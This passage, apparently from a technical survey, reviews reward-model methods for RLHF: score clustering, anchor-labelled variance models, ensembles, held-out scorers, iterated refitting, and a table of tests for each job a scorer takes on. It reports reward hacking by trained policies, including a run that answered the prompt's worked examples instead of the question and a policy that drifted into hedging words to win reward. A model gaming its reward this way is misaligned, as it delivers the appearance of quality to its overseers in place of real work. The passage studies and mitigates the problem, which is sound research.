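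The boundaries between real classes aren't marked, so the team estimates them. It scores each answer four times, randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's internal values each time, to estimate the score's uncertainty. It then clusters answers whose scores are probably close together and assigns the clusters whole-number rewards in order of their average score. This slowed training from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts per minute.

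The table shows the effect on the part of RewardBench 2 that has several correct answers per prompt. Each cell gives the percentage before and after clustering.

| Reward model | Correct answer scored above a wrong one | Equal answers treated as ties | All correct answers above all wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2, 97.4 | 42.4, 52.5 | 99.0, 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1, 96.0 | 45.2, 50.4 | 88.2, 67.7 |
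| GRM | 97.0, 82.6 | 41.4, 78.5 | 83.3, 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3, 85.4 | 35.4, 56.0 | 68.6, 36.3 |

The last column shows a risk for best-of-n. Clustering often gives a wrong answer the same rank as a correct one, and if both are in the top cluster, best-of-n must choose between them at random. A team that clusters scores for training should therefore keep the raw scores for ranking. Clusters don't work for a pool-wide filter either, because they are numbered separately for each prompt.

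Viswanathan and colleagues tested the method in training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using four reward models, two strengths of KL penalty, and three benchmarks. Of the 24 comparisons, 10 improved by more than one standard deviation, and they count none as worse. However, with Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average on MATH fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one run began answering the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. They did not count this drop as worse because that run also raised the standard deviation to 28.3.

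A more controlled experiment tracked correctness during training, using a reward model fitted to preference pairs. Of these pairs, 80% favoured following instructions and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". When the policy trained on the raw scores, its correctness first rose, then fell as hedging came to dominate its answers. Clustering limited the hedging and preserved most of the correctness, while the simpler remedy of cutting off extreme scores failed badly.

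Clustering and win-counting have opposite effects on the differences between answers. Counting wins among a policy's own samples spreads the scores of four equal answers as far apart as those of four very different ones, while clustering removes the signal if it groups all the answers together. Clustering makes more sense when many answers are equivalent, and win-counting when the judge can reliably tell answers apart.

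### Fixing the level with two labels

Neither repair makes scores comparable across prompts. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, propose one that could. Their reward model gives each answer a mean score r and a standard deviation s that represents disagreement among people. Pairwise comparisons can't determine both, because adding a constant to every r, or multiplying every r and s by the same positive number, leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

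The team therefore adds two yes-or-no labels per answer, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of a "yes", and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution,

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1).$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. An answer that passes the lower threshold 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If it passed the lower threshold 98% of the time, the mean would still be 1, but the standard deviation would be about 1. Because the thresholds are the same for every prompt, the labels also determine the level of the scores, which pairwise fitting leaves undetermined.

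The quality of the labels depends on their source. Fang and colleagues took them from another reward model's scores or from DeepSeek judges, and split those scores at two thresholds. If the other reward model has prompt shifts, the new one can inherit them. Human ratings would be a safer source, as they were for the reward models fitted to correct average ratings.

Labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model fitted to the MultiPref dataset to 80.4%, from 71.7% with ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting. But accuracy on a separate test of human preferences fell slightly, from 59.3% to 58.2%. With a smaller model, half of the labels gave most of the benefit.

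Fang and colleagues then used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. In best-of-n, the reward models with anchor labels chose better answers than those without. In PPO they stayed stable, while the version with a standard deviation but no labels soon led to overoptimisation. The team didn't test them as filters or metrics, where comparable score levels matter most.

The estimated uncertainty can also make selection more cautious. Scoring each answer by a low quantile, r + Φ⁻¹(q)s with q below ½, gave better best-of-n results. At q = 0.1, an answer with r = 1.2 and s = 1 scores −0.08, so it ranks below one with r = 1.0 and s = 0.2, which scores 0.74. In a data filter, the same rule would remove answers that people disagree about, including good answers on matters of taste.

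### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results, so that one model's mistake counts for less. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five. When they used a single reward model to pick summaries by best-of-n, a larger reward model scored the picks above the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and to 90% with one whose members came from five pretraining runs. PaLM 2, prompted to act as a judge, also rated both kinds of ensemble above single models.

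In reinforcement learning, quality was least likely to fall as the training objective rose when the reward came from an ensemble of models from different pretraining runs. But these ensembles didn't remove errors that every member shared. When a summariser was trained for factual accuracy, all the reward models gave higher scores to short summaries with few numbers, and the ensembles helped little.

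Running five models costs five times as much as running one, and most teams can't do five pretraining runs. Combining public reward models would be cheaper, but their scores need to be on a common scale before averaging.

Prompt shifts cause a further problem for medians. If two of three reward models score answer A one point above answer B, and the third scores B one point above A, the median favours A. But if the models' shifts for this prompt are +10, −10 and 0 respectively, the third model's score is always the middle one, so the median favours B even though two of the three models score A higher. A mean would still favour A.

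Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty to the fitting loss:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r)\big)^2.$$

The penalty pulls each pair's average score towards zero, whatever the prompt. That makes medians meaningful but could weaken real differences in quality between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average made filters worse for that reason, so before a team filters with a reward model trained with this penalty, it should test the pool the model keeps.

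### Keeping one scorer out of the process

A held-out scorer measures the system but takes no part in building it. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an early version by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their preference data in two and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy on one model and measured it with the other. Both models' scores rose, but they diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point.

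Splitting the data leaves less for each model, which may matter little if the dataset is large. If the attainable gain grows with the square root of log M, as Aouad and colleagues found, going from 300,000 comparisons to 150,000 would lower the gain by only a few percent. But if there are only a few thousand comparisons, half may be too few to fit a useful reward model.

A gap between the two models' scores is a clear warning, but agreement is weak reassurance because the models can share errors. Statistical corrections such as MintAdjust have the same limit.

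### Refitting as the policy changes

Regularly refitting the scorer on the current policy's answers, as in Llama 2, addresses the scoring errors that training exposes. The Qwen Team argues that refitting has to continue for as long as the policy improves, because no fixed scorer stays reliable.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of refitting the reward model. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human annotators. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts.

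Overoptimisation became less severe with each round, and the true reward rose. But most versions gained little after the third round, and every version still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Fitting each new reward model to all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the latest batch or a fixed-size sample.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust option, although it discards earlier training. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from bad habits they had learned early on, so switching to a better scorer doesn't always fix the policy.

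Training on all the data takes more computation each round. Over four rounds, the reward models train on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 prompts' worth of comparisons, or 10,000 in total instead of 4,000. With human annotators, the new labels would probably cost more than the computation. Because the experiments used small models and simulated labels, they don't show how many rounds a large system would need. Following Malik and colleagues' advice to reuse a recipe instead of a checkpoint also requires additional training.

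Refitting can also disrupt the scorer's other jobs, because the new model's scores may have a different zero point and scale. Teams that refit for training should keep a frozen scorer for tracking progress and set filter thresholds again after each refit.

### Tests before a scorer takes on a new job

These repairs give a scorer different properties, so the right test depends on the job. In the table, "published" means researchers have used the test and learned something useful from it, and "inferred" means the case for the test rests on related results.

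| New job | Test | Warning sign | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward, before training | Score about 10 of the policy's answers to each of several hundred prompts. Measure reward variance, and accuracy on a labelled sample | Scores barely differ within prompts, or differ in the wrong order | Published by Razin and colleagues for methods that keep the size of gaps; weak for GRPO |
| Training reward, during training | Have a trusted "oracle" grade answers to a fixed set of prompts at every checkpoint | The reward rises while the oracle's grade stalls or falls | Published by Huang and colleagues for mathematics verifiers and by Viswanathan and colleagues for hedging |
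| Best-of-n | Measure the true quality of the top choice at several values of n, up to the largest planned | Quality falls as n grows | Published by Gao and colleagues and by Khalaf and colleagues |
| Data filter | Rate a sample of the retained pool and compare it with a random sample. Check which kinds of prompt remain | Ratings are no better than random, or whole subjects disappear | Published by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski for ratings; inferred for the quality of the next model |
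| Evaluation metric | Compare scores with human ratings, both on outputs the scorer has shaped and on outputs it hasn't | Shaped outputs score higher at the same human rating | Published by Pombal and colleagues for one translation direction; inferred for other tasks |
| Any job after refitting | Rescore a fixed set of answers and repeat that job's test | Score levels or the retained pool change sharply | Inferred |
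| Several jobs in sequence | Build a small matching system that uses a different scorer at one stage | The original system leads only on the shared scorer | Inferred |

The oracle check takes a lot of work because the team has to repeat it throughout training, and a small sample can miss a decline. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 questions at each checkpoint, which gives a pass rate to within about 3 percentage points. With 100 questions, the margin is about 10 points, enough to hide a serious drop until several checkpoints later.
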